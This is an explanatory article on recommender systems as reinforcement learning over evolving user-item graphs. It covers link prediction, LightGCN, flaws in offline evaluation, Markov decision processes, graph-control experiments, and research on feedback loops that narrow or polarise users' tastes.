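# Recommender systems as reinforcement learning on evolving user-item graphs

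## Recommenders, user-item graphs and reinforcement learning

A recommender is software that chooses which items or people to show a user. Online shops use recommenders to pick the products shown beside a shopping basket, and social networks use them to pick posts and possible friends. Catalogues are usually too large to look through, so what a user sees, and can therefore choose, depends heavily on the recommender.

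Engineers can train a recommender to predict which item a user will choose next, and then show the most likely items. They can also train it to choose what to show so as to maximize the total of some quantity, such as profit, over a visit or over years. The second approach uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Both approaches learn from a record of which users chose which items, and every recommendation that a user accepts adds an entry to that record.

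### The graph and its missing links

Take a shop with three customers and four products. A 1 marks a purchase.

| | Camera | Tripod | Video recorder | Games console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table can also be drawn as a *user-item graph*, a network with a node for each user and each item and a link for every 1 in the table. The links record views, clicks or purchases. Every link joins a user to an item, so the graph is "bipartite". In *Graph Convolutional Matrix Completion*, van den Berg, Kipf and Welling (2017) treated the table and the graph as equivalent representations of the same data, and recommendation as *link prediction*, which means estimating which missing link will form next.

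Five of the shop's twelve possible links are missing. Real graphs are much emptier. *Dot Product is All You Need* (2024) uses a benchmark from the location-sharing network Gowalla that has 29,858 users, 40,981 places and about a million links, so 99.92% of the possible links are missing.

Ben lacks a tripod and a console. *Collaborative filtering* predicts which he will buy from other customers' behaviour, without using information about the products themselves. Ben shares two purchases with Ana and one with Cleo, so Ana's purchases are the better guide. She owns a tripod, so the tripod is the better guess. Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, compared this to asking friends which film to rent, except that online the "friends" are strangers whose past choices happen to predict one's own.

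Counting shared purchases works badly when most pairs of customers have no purchases in common. *Matrix factorization*, for years the dominant form of collaborative filtering, gives each user and item a short vector of numbers. The score of a user-item pair is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training adjusts the vectors until these scores reproduce the known entries of the table, and the same vectors then give scores for the missing entries.

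A *graph neural network* goes a step further and computes each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, then repeats the step so that information travels along longer paths. The barest version is LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, built by stripping an earlier design of most of its machinery. In each round a user's new vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the items that the user has chosen:

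$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\, e_i^{(k)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items linked to user $u$, and $N_i$ is the set of users linked to item $i$. Items get new vectors by the same rule, with users and items swapped. A node's final vector is the average of its vectors from all rounds, and the score of a user-item pair is again the inner product of their final vectors.

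In the shop, Ben's vector after one round is 0.50 of the camera's plus 0.41 of the video recorder's, which counts for less because everybody bought one. After two rounds, his vector contains 0.34 of Ana's starting vector and 0.17 of Cleo's, though no link joins him directly to either. If the starting vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the tripod now outscores the console by five to three, before any training. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), training typically adjusts the starting vectors so that each user's linked items score above unlinked ones.

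### Testing on links that already exist

*On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (Malitesta, Mancino and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to test the scores, which is to hide some of the graph's links, train the model on the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden links. In the shop, researchers might delete the link between Ana and the video recorder and see whether the model ranks the recorder at the top of Ana's list.

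A common way to choose which links to hide is to split them at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* that a random split can leak future information into training, because the model may train on a purchase from June and then be tested on one from May. Splitting by date avoids this. Neither split requires live users, and anyone with the dataset can repeat the test, which helps explain its popularity. Mancino and colleagues cite a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on such offline evaluation.

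Zeros in the record are ambiguous. Ben has no console, perhaps because he dislikes games or perhaps because the shop never showed him one, and the record looks the same in both cases. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) attributes this ambiguity to the system having exposed only some of its items. During training, the missing link pushes the console down Ben's list. During testing, a recommender that ranks the console first for Ben gets a lower score because no hidden link joins the two, even if he would have bought a console had he seen one.

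In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) recast the problem as one of causal inference, in which showing a user an item is like giving a patient a drug. The records cover only the "treatments" that users happened to get or sought out, and these were not assigned at random. Judging a new set of recommendations therefore requires estimating what would have happened under a treatment that many users never had. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving rare interactions more weight and common ones less, but weighting doesn't help with items the old system never showed, because there are no interactions to weight.

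In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested how badly this distorts the results. They ranked about a hundred versions of standard recommenders by the hidden-link method, then ranked them again on data with far fewer gaps. For films, the fuller data came from 51 users of the rating site MovieLens, who had stated their interest in films that several algorithms had proposed. For short videos, it came from the platform Kuaishou, which had shown 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 clips. Agreement between two rankings runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For films, agreement never exceeded 0.43, and the recommender that did best at filling a list of ten with films people very much wanted to see ranked no higher than 23rd in any hidden-link test.

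For the videos, agreement was negative in every variant of the test and fell as low as −0.59. Recommenders that scored well on hidden links tended to score poorly when tested on users who had seen almost everything. Some of that reversal may come from the dataset's lack of a usable time order and from models that treated watching time as a rating. Parajuli and colleagues did not separate these causes. But even the film result is poor for a method that most of the field depends on.

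Even a complete table would record what Ben thinks of a console today, but not how the shop showing him one today affects what he does next week. Shani and colleagues objected in 2005 that predictive accuracy does not measure how suggestions influence behaviour, so they treated recommendation as a series of decisions.

### One visit as a decision process

The standard model of such a series is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The *state* is the situation in which the recommender has to choose. Shani and colleagues used the last three items that the customer had bought, so Ben's state is a camera, a video recorder and an empty slot. The *action* is the item that the recommender shows. The *transition* is the move to the next state, which is random because Ben may take the item, buy something else or buy nothing. The *reward* is the number that engineers train the recommender to maximize,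 here the net profit on whatever Ben buys. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and the action.

A *policy* is the rule by which a recommender chooses what to show in each situation. To find a good one, it helps to know the *value* of each action, which is the immediate reward to expect from it plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

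$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Some invented numbers show what the second term does. Suppose that the shop shows Ben one item and he either buys it or leaves. He would buy the tripod with probability 0.3, for a profit of €10, and the console with probability 0.2, for a profit of €12. Someone who has just bought a tripod is worth another €1 on the next screen. Someone who has just bought a console is worth another €8, because consoles need games. The values are then

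$$Q(\text{tripod}) = 0.3\,(10 + 1\gamma), \qquad Q(\text{console}) = 0.2\,(12 + 8\gamma).$$

The tripod scores higher than the console at γ = 0 (3.00 to 2.40), but the console scores higher at γ = 0.9 (3.84 to 3.27). The order changes at about γ = 0.46, although nothing about Ben changes.

A *myopic recommender* chooses each recommendation only for its immediate reward (γ = 0). A *long-horizon recommender* chooses recommendations for the sum of present and later rewards. In an example from Shani and colleagues, a shop may do better to suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, than a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6, because camera owners come back for accessories. They also found less obvious sequences in real sales. Readers of Roger Zelazny, a science-fiction author whose novels borrow from myth, often went on to buy books on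 Greek or Hindu mythology, but buyers of mythology books did not seem to go on to buy Zelazny's novels.

Unlike a predictor, the recommender built by Shani and colleagues also ranked each item by how much recommending it would raise the probability of a purchase, multiplied by the value of the state to which the purchase leads. If Ben is going to buy a tripod regardless, showing him one wastes the space, but a hidden-link test would still count that recommendation as fully correct.

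Shops rarely know the transition probabilities. *Q-learning*, one of the methods that Nie, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Reinforcement learning on graphs*, set out, does without them. It keeps a running estimate of every Q(s,a) and, after each step, moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

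Suppose the estimate for showing the console is 3.00, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If Ben buys, the target is 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 19.2 and the estimate rises to 4.62. If he leaves, the target is 0 and the estimate drops to 2.70. Over many customers like Ben, the estimate eventually hovers around the correct value of 3.84.

In this field, the recommender is called the "agent". Chen, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning in recommender systems*, describe the user as the "environment", which the agent acts on. Any change in Ben between one screen and the next, including a change in his interests, is therefore part of the transition.

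### Prediction, bandits and full reinforcement learning

A recommender can be trained on profit without being long-horizon. Two useful checks are whether it *explores*, meaning that it sometimes shows an item to learn how users respond, and whether it accounts for effects that occur after the next click.

| Approach | Explores | Counts later effects | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised prediction | No | No | The tripod, his likeliest next purchase |
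| Bandit | Yes | No | Mostly the tripod, now and then the console as a trial |
| Full reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Mostly the console, if γ is high enough |

A *bandit* takes its name from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns about each one only by pulling its lever, and must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A contextual bandit also uses recorded information about the user. Chen and colleagues describe contextual bandits as the mainstream way of handling live interaction before deep reinforcement learning spread. But a bandit treats each choice separately and doesn't account for how showing Ben a console today might change what he wants tomorrow. A bandit whose reward is profit on the next purchase is therefore still a myopic recommender.

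Shani and colleagues observed that a shop that shows only the items its current estimates favour never gathers the data to correct its estimates of other items. Exploration addresses this gap. Their page had three slots. The first always showed the item with the highest estimated value, and the software filled the other two at random, with higher odds for more valuable items.

The "yes" for exploration in the table's last row does not always hold. Experiments on live customers cost money, and *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common alternative of learning a policy from old logs. Such a system still accounts for later effects, but it must infer them from what an earlier recommender showed, so it again has no data on items that nobody saw.

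### From a bookshop to deep reinforcement learning

MDPs were used for recommendation before the bookshop system. In 2001 Bohnenberger and Jameson modelled a traveller walking through an airport, with a palm-top computer suggesting shops and routes, but they wrote the model by hand and tried it on students. Shani and colleagues ran their system between 2002 and 2004 at Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop with more than 15,000 items. Customers who got its recommendations brought in 28% more profit per visit than customers who got those of a purely predictive model, although a gap that large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time if the two were equally good. Looking ahead may not explain the whole gap, because the MDP system also weighed profit margins and the effect of showing an item. In a simulation built on the MDP, the best policy earned 118.5 shekels a visit, and showing the most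 likely purchases earned 117.0. Few researchers followed for more than a decade. Of the 98 papers Lin and colleagues collected, only a few date from 2005 to 2017, and the number rose from 2018, when *deep* reinforcement learning took hold. In these systems a neural network estimates the values or represents the policy, so engineers no longer need a separate entry for every state, of which the Mitos model had roughly 25,000. A deep recommender can take in a long history of clicks and choose among possibly millions of items.

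## From predicting the next link to controlling the graph

Shani and colleagues' decision process models one customer at a time, and that customer's purchases affect no one else. In a real shop, every purchase also changes the data the software uses to compute other people's recommendations. A recommender that accounts for this has to treat the whole user-item graph as its state.

### The control problem

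The state at time $t$ is $s_t = (G_t, X_t, \theta_t)$, where $G_t$ is the user-item graph and $X_t$ holds the recorded features of its nodes, such as a user's age or an item's price. $\theta_t$ holds the users' *tastes*, meaning how strongly each user is disposed to choose each kind of item at that time. The recommender cannot observe tastes and has to infer them from behaviour, so the problem is a *partially observed* Markov decision process.

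The action $a_t$ is the set of links that the recommender offers, or in other words the user-item pairs that it puts on screens. The transition covers which offers users accept and everything else that changes before the next round: tastes shift, people join and leave, and sellers add and withdraw items. The aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

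Link prediction is the special case with a discount factor of 0 and a reward of 1 for each accepted link. The sum then shrinks to its first term, which is the expected number of offers that users accept in this round:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\,\in\, a_t} P(u \text{ accepts } i \mid s_t)$$

If a user's chance of accepting an item does not depend on what else is on the screen, the best action is to show each user the items they are most likely to accept. A link predictor can rank items by probability, but one trained on old records estimates which links will form, not which would form if the recommender offered them. Shani and colleagues assumed that a recommendation multiplies the chance of a purchase by the same factor for every item, which makes the two rankings the same. The rankings can differ if recommendations help some items more than others.

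As with the tripod and the console, the ranking can change once later rewards count. Suppose that a shop can show a user one of two items, and that every purchase earns a reward of 1. Users accept item X with probability 0.6 and buy nothing afterwards. They accept item Y with probability only 0.2, but everyone who does so goes on to make four further purchases. A link predictor ranks X first, by three to one. If later purchases count in full (γ = 1), the values are

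$$Q(X) = 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6, \qquad Q(Y) = 0.2 \times (1 + 4) = 1.0.$$

With a lower discount factor, the answer depends on when the purchases happen. If all four come on the next visit, Y overtakes X at γ = 0.5. If they come one per visit over four visits, Y overtakes X only when γ exceeds about 0.74.

### Learning to control an epidemic

On a graph, the consequences of an action can also reach other people. Meirom, Maron and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for such problems in *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks*. In their main problem, the nodes are people, the links are contacts that change between steps, and a disease spreads along the links. At each step the agent chooses *k* people to test, and anyone who tests positive goes into quarantine. The agent's input is a record of past contacts and test results, which does not show who is infected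 now. Its objective is to minimize the number of infections summed over time, discounted with γ = 0.99.

A small example shows why testing the likeliest carrier can be a mistake. Two people, $v_1$ and $v_2$, know each other. $v_1$ has $m_1$ other contacts and $v_2$ has $m_2$, none of whom meet anyone else. Yesterday $v_1$ caught the disease and passed it to $v_2$ with probability *p*. From today, every meeting transmits it with certainty, and only one test is available.

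Testing $v_1$ saves $v_1$'s contacts, but if $v_2$ is already infected, all of $v_2$'s contacts will catch the disease. The expected number of infected contacts is $p\,m_2$. Testing $v_2$ gives up $v_1$'s contacts. It also fails to save $v_2$'s contacts if $v_2$ is still healthy, because the test comes back negative and $v_1$ infects $v_2$ afterwards. The expected number is then $m_1 + (1-p)\,m_2$. Testing $v_2$ is at least as good when

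$$m_1 + (1-p)\,m_2 \le p\,m_2, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad 2p \ge 1 + \frac{m_1}{m_2}.$$

With $m_1 = 10$, $m_2 = 100$ and $p = 0.8$, testing $v_1$ leads to 80 infected contacts on average and testing $v_2$ leads to 30, so $v_2$ is the better choice. With $p = 0.5$, the averages are 50 and 60, so $v_1$ is better. A policy that always tests the most likely carrier picks $v_1$ in both cases, just as a link predictor always picks item X.

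Q-learning needs a value for every possible action, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people out of a thousand. Meirom and colleagues therefore used a graph neural network to score each person, and tested the *k* people with the highest scores. Each score depends on the graph within several links of that person, so the network can learn to pick people who make a good set.

The agent's network has one part for infection, which covers direct contacts, and another for information, which gathers evidence from further away. They are separate because a disease crosses one link per step, while a positive test immediately changes the odds of infection for everyone along the chain of contacts that led to it. When Meirom and colleagues removed the information part, the share of simulated epidemics that the agent contained fell from 77% to 62%.

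They trained the network with *proximal policy optimization*. During training, the software draws *k* people at random, favoring those with higher scores, and simulates the outcome. A second network, the critic, estimates the outcome to expect from each state. Each update makes choices that did better than the critic's estimate slightly more likely, so that one lucky run cannot change the policy much.

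Some comparison methods used the same kind of graph network but learned to predict who was infected, while others had no graph network. The table shows the share of people who stayed healthy with two tests per step on artificial networks that had a few highly connected hubs.

| Training | Without a graph network | With a graph network |
|---|---|---|
| To predict who is infected | 13% | 34% |
| By reinforcement learning | 17% | 52% |

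Reinforcement learning added 4 points without the graph network and 18 points with it. On networks made of three tight communities, the predictor found substantially more infected people than the reinforcement learner but contained the epidemic in only 2% of runs. The reinforcement learner, which had learned to find the people who connected the communities, contained it in 53%.

Meirom and colleagues trained the agent on artificial networks of 1,000 people and then tried it on five larger ones, where it beat every alternative they tested. On a network of 103,425 people based on Wi-Fi hotspot records from Montreal, it kept 40% of people healthy, compared with 23% for the best alternative. The advantage depends on how dense the network is. Most methods can cut the chains of infection in a sparse network, and a very dense one has no critical people to find. On a dense model of Portland, the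 agent kept 3.7% of people healthy, compared with 1.6% for the best alternative.

The second problem, *influence maximization*, is closer to recommendation. An advertiser picks a few people at each step and tries to win them over, and those who are won over may persuade their contacts. The advertiser learns of a success only when somebody reveals it, for instance by clicking on an ad. The agent reached the most people on three of five networks and fell slightly behind on the other two. Its largest lead was on a friendship network from the music service Deezer, where it reached 5.8% of people and the best alternative reached 0.25%. Under a different rule, where people are won over only after enough of their contacts have been, the agent reached the most people on all four networks tested.

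These experiments were all simulations. Many of the networks were real, but Meirom and colleagues wrote the rules by which disease and influence spread, and they gave the agent the transmission probability of each contact. A shop has no comparable figure for how likely one customer is to persuade another to buy a product.

### From choosing people to offering links

The agent that Meirom and colleagues trained changes the states of nodes by quarantining or persuading people. Quarantine can remove a person's contacts, but the agent cannot propose new links. A recommender changes the graph mainly through the links that it proposes and users accept, so applying the method to recommended links is an extension that Meirom and colleagues did not test. *Non-Progressive Influence Maximization in Dynamic Social Networks* (2024) also combines deep reinforcement learning with a model of a changing network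 to choose which people to influence.

The extension would be small if there were only one product to sell. Showing Ben the product would be an attempt to move him from "does not own it" to "owns it", and the agent could score users as before. With a full catalogue, the agent would have to score user-item pairs, of which the Gowalla benchmark has 1.2 billion. It would also have to track each user's tastes, which are harder to describe than the few stages of an infection.

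### How one user's choice affects the others

One user's purchase can affect another user through the recommendation model. In the shop with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the graph neural network LightGCN scored the tripod above the console for Ben by five to three. Suppose the shop now persuades Ana to buy a console. Her purchase creates two new paths through her from Ben to the console, so even though Ben has done nothing, his scores change to about five to four in favour of the console.

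The shop trains one model on every user's behaviour. Showing Ben an unfamiliar item produces information that helps the shop serve other customers, so the trial can be worth more than Ben's own purchases suggest. Learning from users' behaviour can also harm some of them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how groups that a model predicts poorly get worse recommendations, use the platform less and so supply less data, which keeps the predictions poor. Popular items, by contrast, get more clicks because they are shown more often, and those clicks lead the model to recommend them even more.

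De Pasquale and colleagues object that much of the literature models users as independent, although friends and communities also help form their opinions. Varied recommendations may do little for somebody who talks only to like-minded friends. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier model of one user and one recommender to many users who influence each other. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which, when users have no social ties, a recommender that aims only to satisfy them gathers them into clusters around particular creators. Choosing content near the average opinion of each user's social neighbourhood brings the clusters closer together but lowers satisfaction.

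Creators respond too, and may stop producing if too few people see their work. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and three groups of users, of 100, 100 and 10 people. Both large groups prefer Creator 1, who gives each person a utility of 0.9. Each person in the small group gets 0.9 from Creator 2 and only 0.2 from Creator 1. If every user sees their favourite creator, Creator 2 reaches 10 of 210 people, or 4.8%. Creators in this model tend to leave when their share falls below 10%, so Creator 2 almost certainly leaves, and the highest utility available to the small group drops from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

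A recommender that planned further ahead would still let Creator 2 leave if its reward were the sum of everyone's utility. The extra audience that would lose the least is the second large group, whose members get 0.4 from Creator 2 and so lose 0.5 each when they see Creator 2 instead of Creator 1. Giving Creator 2 an 87% chance of staying means diverting 15 of these people in every round, which loses 7.5 in utility per round. If Creator 2 leaves, the small group loses 7 per round. De Pasquale and colleagues protect such creators with an explicit constraint, such as a minimum share of exposure.

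In other cases, looking ahead does help creators. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, model a platform where having more creators makes the service more useful to viewers, and vice versa. They warn against myopic policies there, because spreading exposure among groups of creators can increase the numbers of both viewers and creators.

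### A separate decision process for each user

The full problem is far too large to solve exactly. A graph with *n* users and *m* items has $2^{nm}$ possible sets of links. That is 4,096 for three customers and four products, and 2 to the power of 1.2 billion for Gowalla. These counts leave out users' tastes. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose ten places to show a single Gowalla user. Meirom and colleagues point out that even influence maximization with a single round of choices is computationally hard.

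Data on the whole graph are also scarce. A platform with a million users can learn how individuals respond from a million histories, but it has only one history of its graph and can't rerun it under another policy.

Recommenders based on reinforcement learning commonly model each user as a separate decision process and share one policy across all users. Shani and colleagues used a customer's last few purchases as the state, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling*, used the items that a user had most recently responded well to. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) still represents the state by the items the user has interacted with. These states do not explicitly include friends, creators or other customers.

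Nothing is lost if users really are independent. In that case the transition splits into one factor per user,

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_u P(s'_u \mid s_u, a_u),$$

and if the reward is also a sum over users, the best policy for the whole graph is the best policy for each user taken alone. A change to the example of items X and Y shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that the four further purchases come from four friends who copy the buyer. Y is still worth 1.0 to the shop, but in the buyer's own process it leads to a single purchase and has a value of 0.2. X now wins at every discount factor. The friends' purchases do enter the data, but as events in the friends' own processes, where nothing connects them to the recommendation that caused them.

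Using the graph to describe each user doesn't solve this. Ben's LightGCN vector already contains information from Ana's purchases, but a recommender that uses this vector as his state will still give a recommendation no credit for how Ben's purchase later affects Ana.

Small effects between users can add up when they point the same way, because the same policy chooses for everybody. In the example with three creators, the recommendations together determine whether Creator 2 stays, though no single one does. This weakens one defence of the approximation, that a single user rarely has much effect on anyone else. Meirom and colleagues compromised by making each score depend on a neighbourhood of a few links. They acknowledge that this may work less well when distant parts of the graph affect each other.

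### The control-theory version

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has its own way of writing the problem. De Pasquale and colleagues give users, recommender and creators each an internal state *x* and an output *y*. For users, the equations are

$$x^u_{t+1} = f^u(x^u_t,\, y^r_t), \qquad y^u_t = g^u(x^u_t,\, y^r_t).$$

Here $y^r_t$ is what the recommender shows. The function $f^u$ determines how this changes the user's internal state, including opinions and tastes, and $g^u$ determines what the user does. Together with similar equations for the recommender and the creators, these functions serve as the transition in the Markov decision process. The long-run objective is again a discounted sum. In a single round without constraints, utility is a sum over users, so ranking items by relevance for each user separately is optimal. This corresponds to link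 prediction at γ = 0.

Reinforcement learning and control theory differ mostly in where the transition model comes from. A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing the transitions and learns from experience. Control theorists tend to write the equations down first, which lets them prove what a policy will do. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) take the control approach to a network in which each user's opinions respond to friends, the user's own inner beliefs, opinions on related topics and recommendations. The recommender is rewarded for engagement, which is high when recommendations match opinions. It is penalized for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would have settled without it, and for making strong recommendations.

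Their main condition is easy to derive for one user with one opinion *x*, if the opinion would settle at 0 without any recommendations. Showing a recommendation *u* then has the cost

$$(w_D + w_P)\,x^2 \;-\; w_{EN}\,x u \;+\; w_{EX}\,u^2,$$

where the four weights apply to deviation, polarization, engagement and effort. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u = w_{EN}\,x / (2 w_{EX})$, and substituting it leaves

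$$\left(w_D + w_P - \frac{w_{EN}^2}{4\,w_{EX}}\right) x^2.$$

More extreme opinions lower the score when the bracket is positive and raise it when the bracket is negative. In the positive case, the best policy keeps the system stable. The engagement weight is squared, so doubling it requires penalties on deviation and polarization that are four times as large. Mariano and Frasca give three examples with too much weight on engagement. In two of them, the optimal policy lets opinions grow without limit, and in the third, no optimal policy exists for some starting points.

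These proofs assume that the recommender knows the social network, that the network never changes, and that everyone's opinions are visible. Even then, the best recommendation for one user may depend on the opinions of everybody in the network. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), allowed each recommendation to use only some users' opinions. This made the problem *nonconvex*, meaning that a search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so the researchers solved simplified versions. In a test network of 20 users with opinions on three topics, they found a trade-off between performance and how local the information was.

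The equations that govern real platforms are not known. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the models behind today's recommenders as far less reliable than those in classical control engineering. They say the field's major challenges include the scarcity of validated models of how users and creators respond, and the difficulty of following the same people long enough to build such models.

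## How recommendations change the graph and the users

When Ben accepts a recommended tripod, the shop adds a link between him and the tripod to its records and trains the next version of its model on that link. Ben's tastes may change too. If he takes up photography, he may become interested in a lens that would have bored him last month. Either change can happen without the other. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that a recommender can bias its own training data even if everyone's tastes stay fixed.

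Neither change requires the recommender to plan ahead.

### Models that train on their own output

In *Enhancing the long-term performance of recommender system*, Xue, Zhang and Zeng (2019) simulated changes in the records alone. Their recommender used *mass diffusion*, which scores items by spreading a quantity through the user-item graph. Each item Ben owns starts with one unit and divides it equally among its buyers. Each buyer then divides what arrives equally among everything they own, and an item's score is the amount that reaches it. In the shop with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the tripod scores 0.28 for Ben and the console 0.17, the same five-to-three ratio that LightGCN gave.

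If Ben takes the tripod, its score for Cleo doubles, even if he bought it only because the shop suggested it.

Xue and colleagues ran this loop on data from seven websites, including 943 users and 1,682 films from MovieLens. They hid 10% of the links for testing. In each round, every user accepted the top-ranked item, which added a link, and the simulation deleted one of that user's links at random. The hidden links never changed, so the test always measured how well the recommender could find films that people had liked at the start, as if their tastes were constant.

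On MovieLens, accuracy fell for about 250 rounds and then levelled off. The decline is unsurprising because an average user starts with about 53 training links, and only about 1% of them remain after 250 random deletions. By then, the recommender is predicting users' original tastes from data made almost entirely of its own recommendations. Popularity also became more concentrated, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a single item has all the links.

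In the simulation, the crude change of replacing each user's top-ranked film with the one ranked 300th improved long-run accuracy on MovieLens by 38% and kept concentration near its initial level. Using the 20th film helped little, because that film was usually popular too. The 1,000th was so unrelated to the user's history that the new link carried little information about taste. The best position ranged from 20 to 470 across the datasets and tended to be further down the ranking in denser ones. On the bookmarking site Delicious, where users had fewer than six links on average, accuracy improved slightly even without a replacement, because the new links let the algorithm reach items it couldn't reach before.

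These effects are large because of two assumptions: that users accept whatever the recommender puts first, even if it comes from 300th place, and that the system drops an old link for every new one. The decline would be slower for a shop that kept its old records.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates Amazon customers who sometimes follow recommendations and otherwise choose for themselves. The feedback loop seemed to broaden what each customer bought while concentrating total demand on a few products. A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening data from the music site Last.fm and revised the finding about individuals. Simulated users who followed more recommendations tended to end up with more varied purchases than those who followed fewer. But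 at any fixed rate of following recommendations, each user's choices became less varied over time, with every recommender and on both datasets.

It is less clear whether the recommenders caused this narrowing. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were, not the decline in variety over time. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or in their own history. Habits like these could narrow people's choices without any recommender.

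### Interest that grows or fades with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled changes in taste. In their simulations, a number μ measures a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. That is 50% at μ = 0 and 73% at μ = 1. Each time the recommender shows the item, interest changes by a fixed amount δ:

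$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if the user does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose δ is 0.01 and Ben's interest in tripods starts at 1. He clicks more often than not, so his interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average, which makes the next click more likely. After 500 showings, he clicks about 99% of the time. If he had started at −1, he would now click about 1% of the time. If he had started at 0, his interest could have risen or fallen, depending on a few early clicks.

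Jiang and colleagues call interest *strongly degenerate* if it moves ever further from its starting point and never comes back. They prove that this happens if each step has a limited size and the average outward push stays above a fixed minimum once interest is extreme enough. The rule above meets these conditions when δ is positive.

When δ is negative, the same rule describes boredom. Each click lowers interest, so users tire of items they like and slowly warm to items they ignore. With δ = −0.01, interest stays near 0, almost always between −0.3 and 0.3. Jiang and colleagues drew both positive and negative values of δ in their simulations and stated that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but their theorem supports this only for the positive values.

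They also define a *weak* degeneracy, in which interest exceeds every bound at some point but may return. This holds for negative δ, but only because a random process with unlimited time eventually makes even extremely unlikely excursions. A taste can therefore be weakly degenerate and, in practice, stay where it is.

In a simpler version without randomness, interest follows $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. It settles at $-b/k$ if *k* is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially from almost any starting point if *k* is positive. The sign of *k* therefore determines whether the effect of exposure reinforces itself or wears off, but that sign cannot be derived from the theory.

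The simulations compared five recommenders, each of which showed one user five of 100 items at every step. One of them, the myopic "Oracle", had exact data on the user's current interests and showed the five items with the highest values. It shifted the user's tastes much faster than a recommender that picked items at random. Both what it showed and what the user liked soon narrowed to five items.

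The Oracle ranked items by the user's current interest, without using δ. Users lose interest in items with a negative δ as they see them, so those items eventually drop out of the top five, while items with a positive δ tend to stay. Ranking by current interest therefore unintentionally selects items that become more interesting to the user through exposure. A recommender that ranked items directly by δ shifted tastes even faster.

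Two bandits, which had to learn the user's interests from clicks, shifted those interests more slowly than the Oracle did. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's rankings sped up the shift, but adding more slowed it down. A little noise helped because it led the Oracle to items with a larger δ. The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items. When the catalogue grew in proportion to time, the bandits and the random recommender no longer pushed interest ever further out, although the Oracle still did.

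### Tastes that move towards liked items

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes by a vector $p_t$ and each item by a vector $q$, all of length 1. How much the user likes an item is the inner product of the two, as in matrix factorization, and runs from −1 to 1. Seeing item $q_t$ changes the user's tastes to

$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

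which the model then rescales to length 1. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable the user is. A liked item pulls tastes towards itself and a disliked one pushes them away, in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

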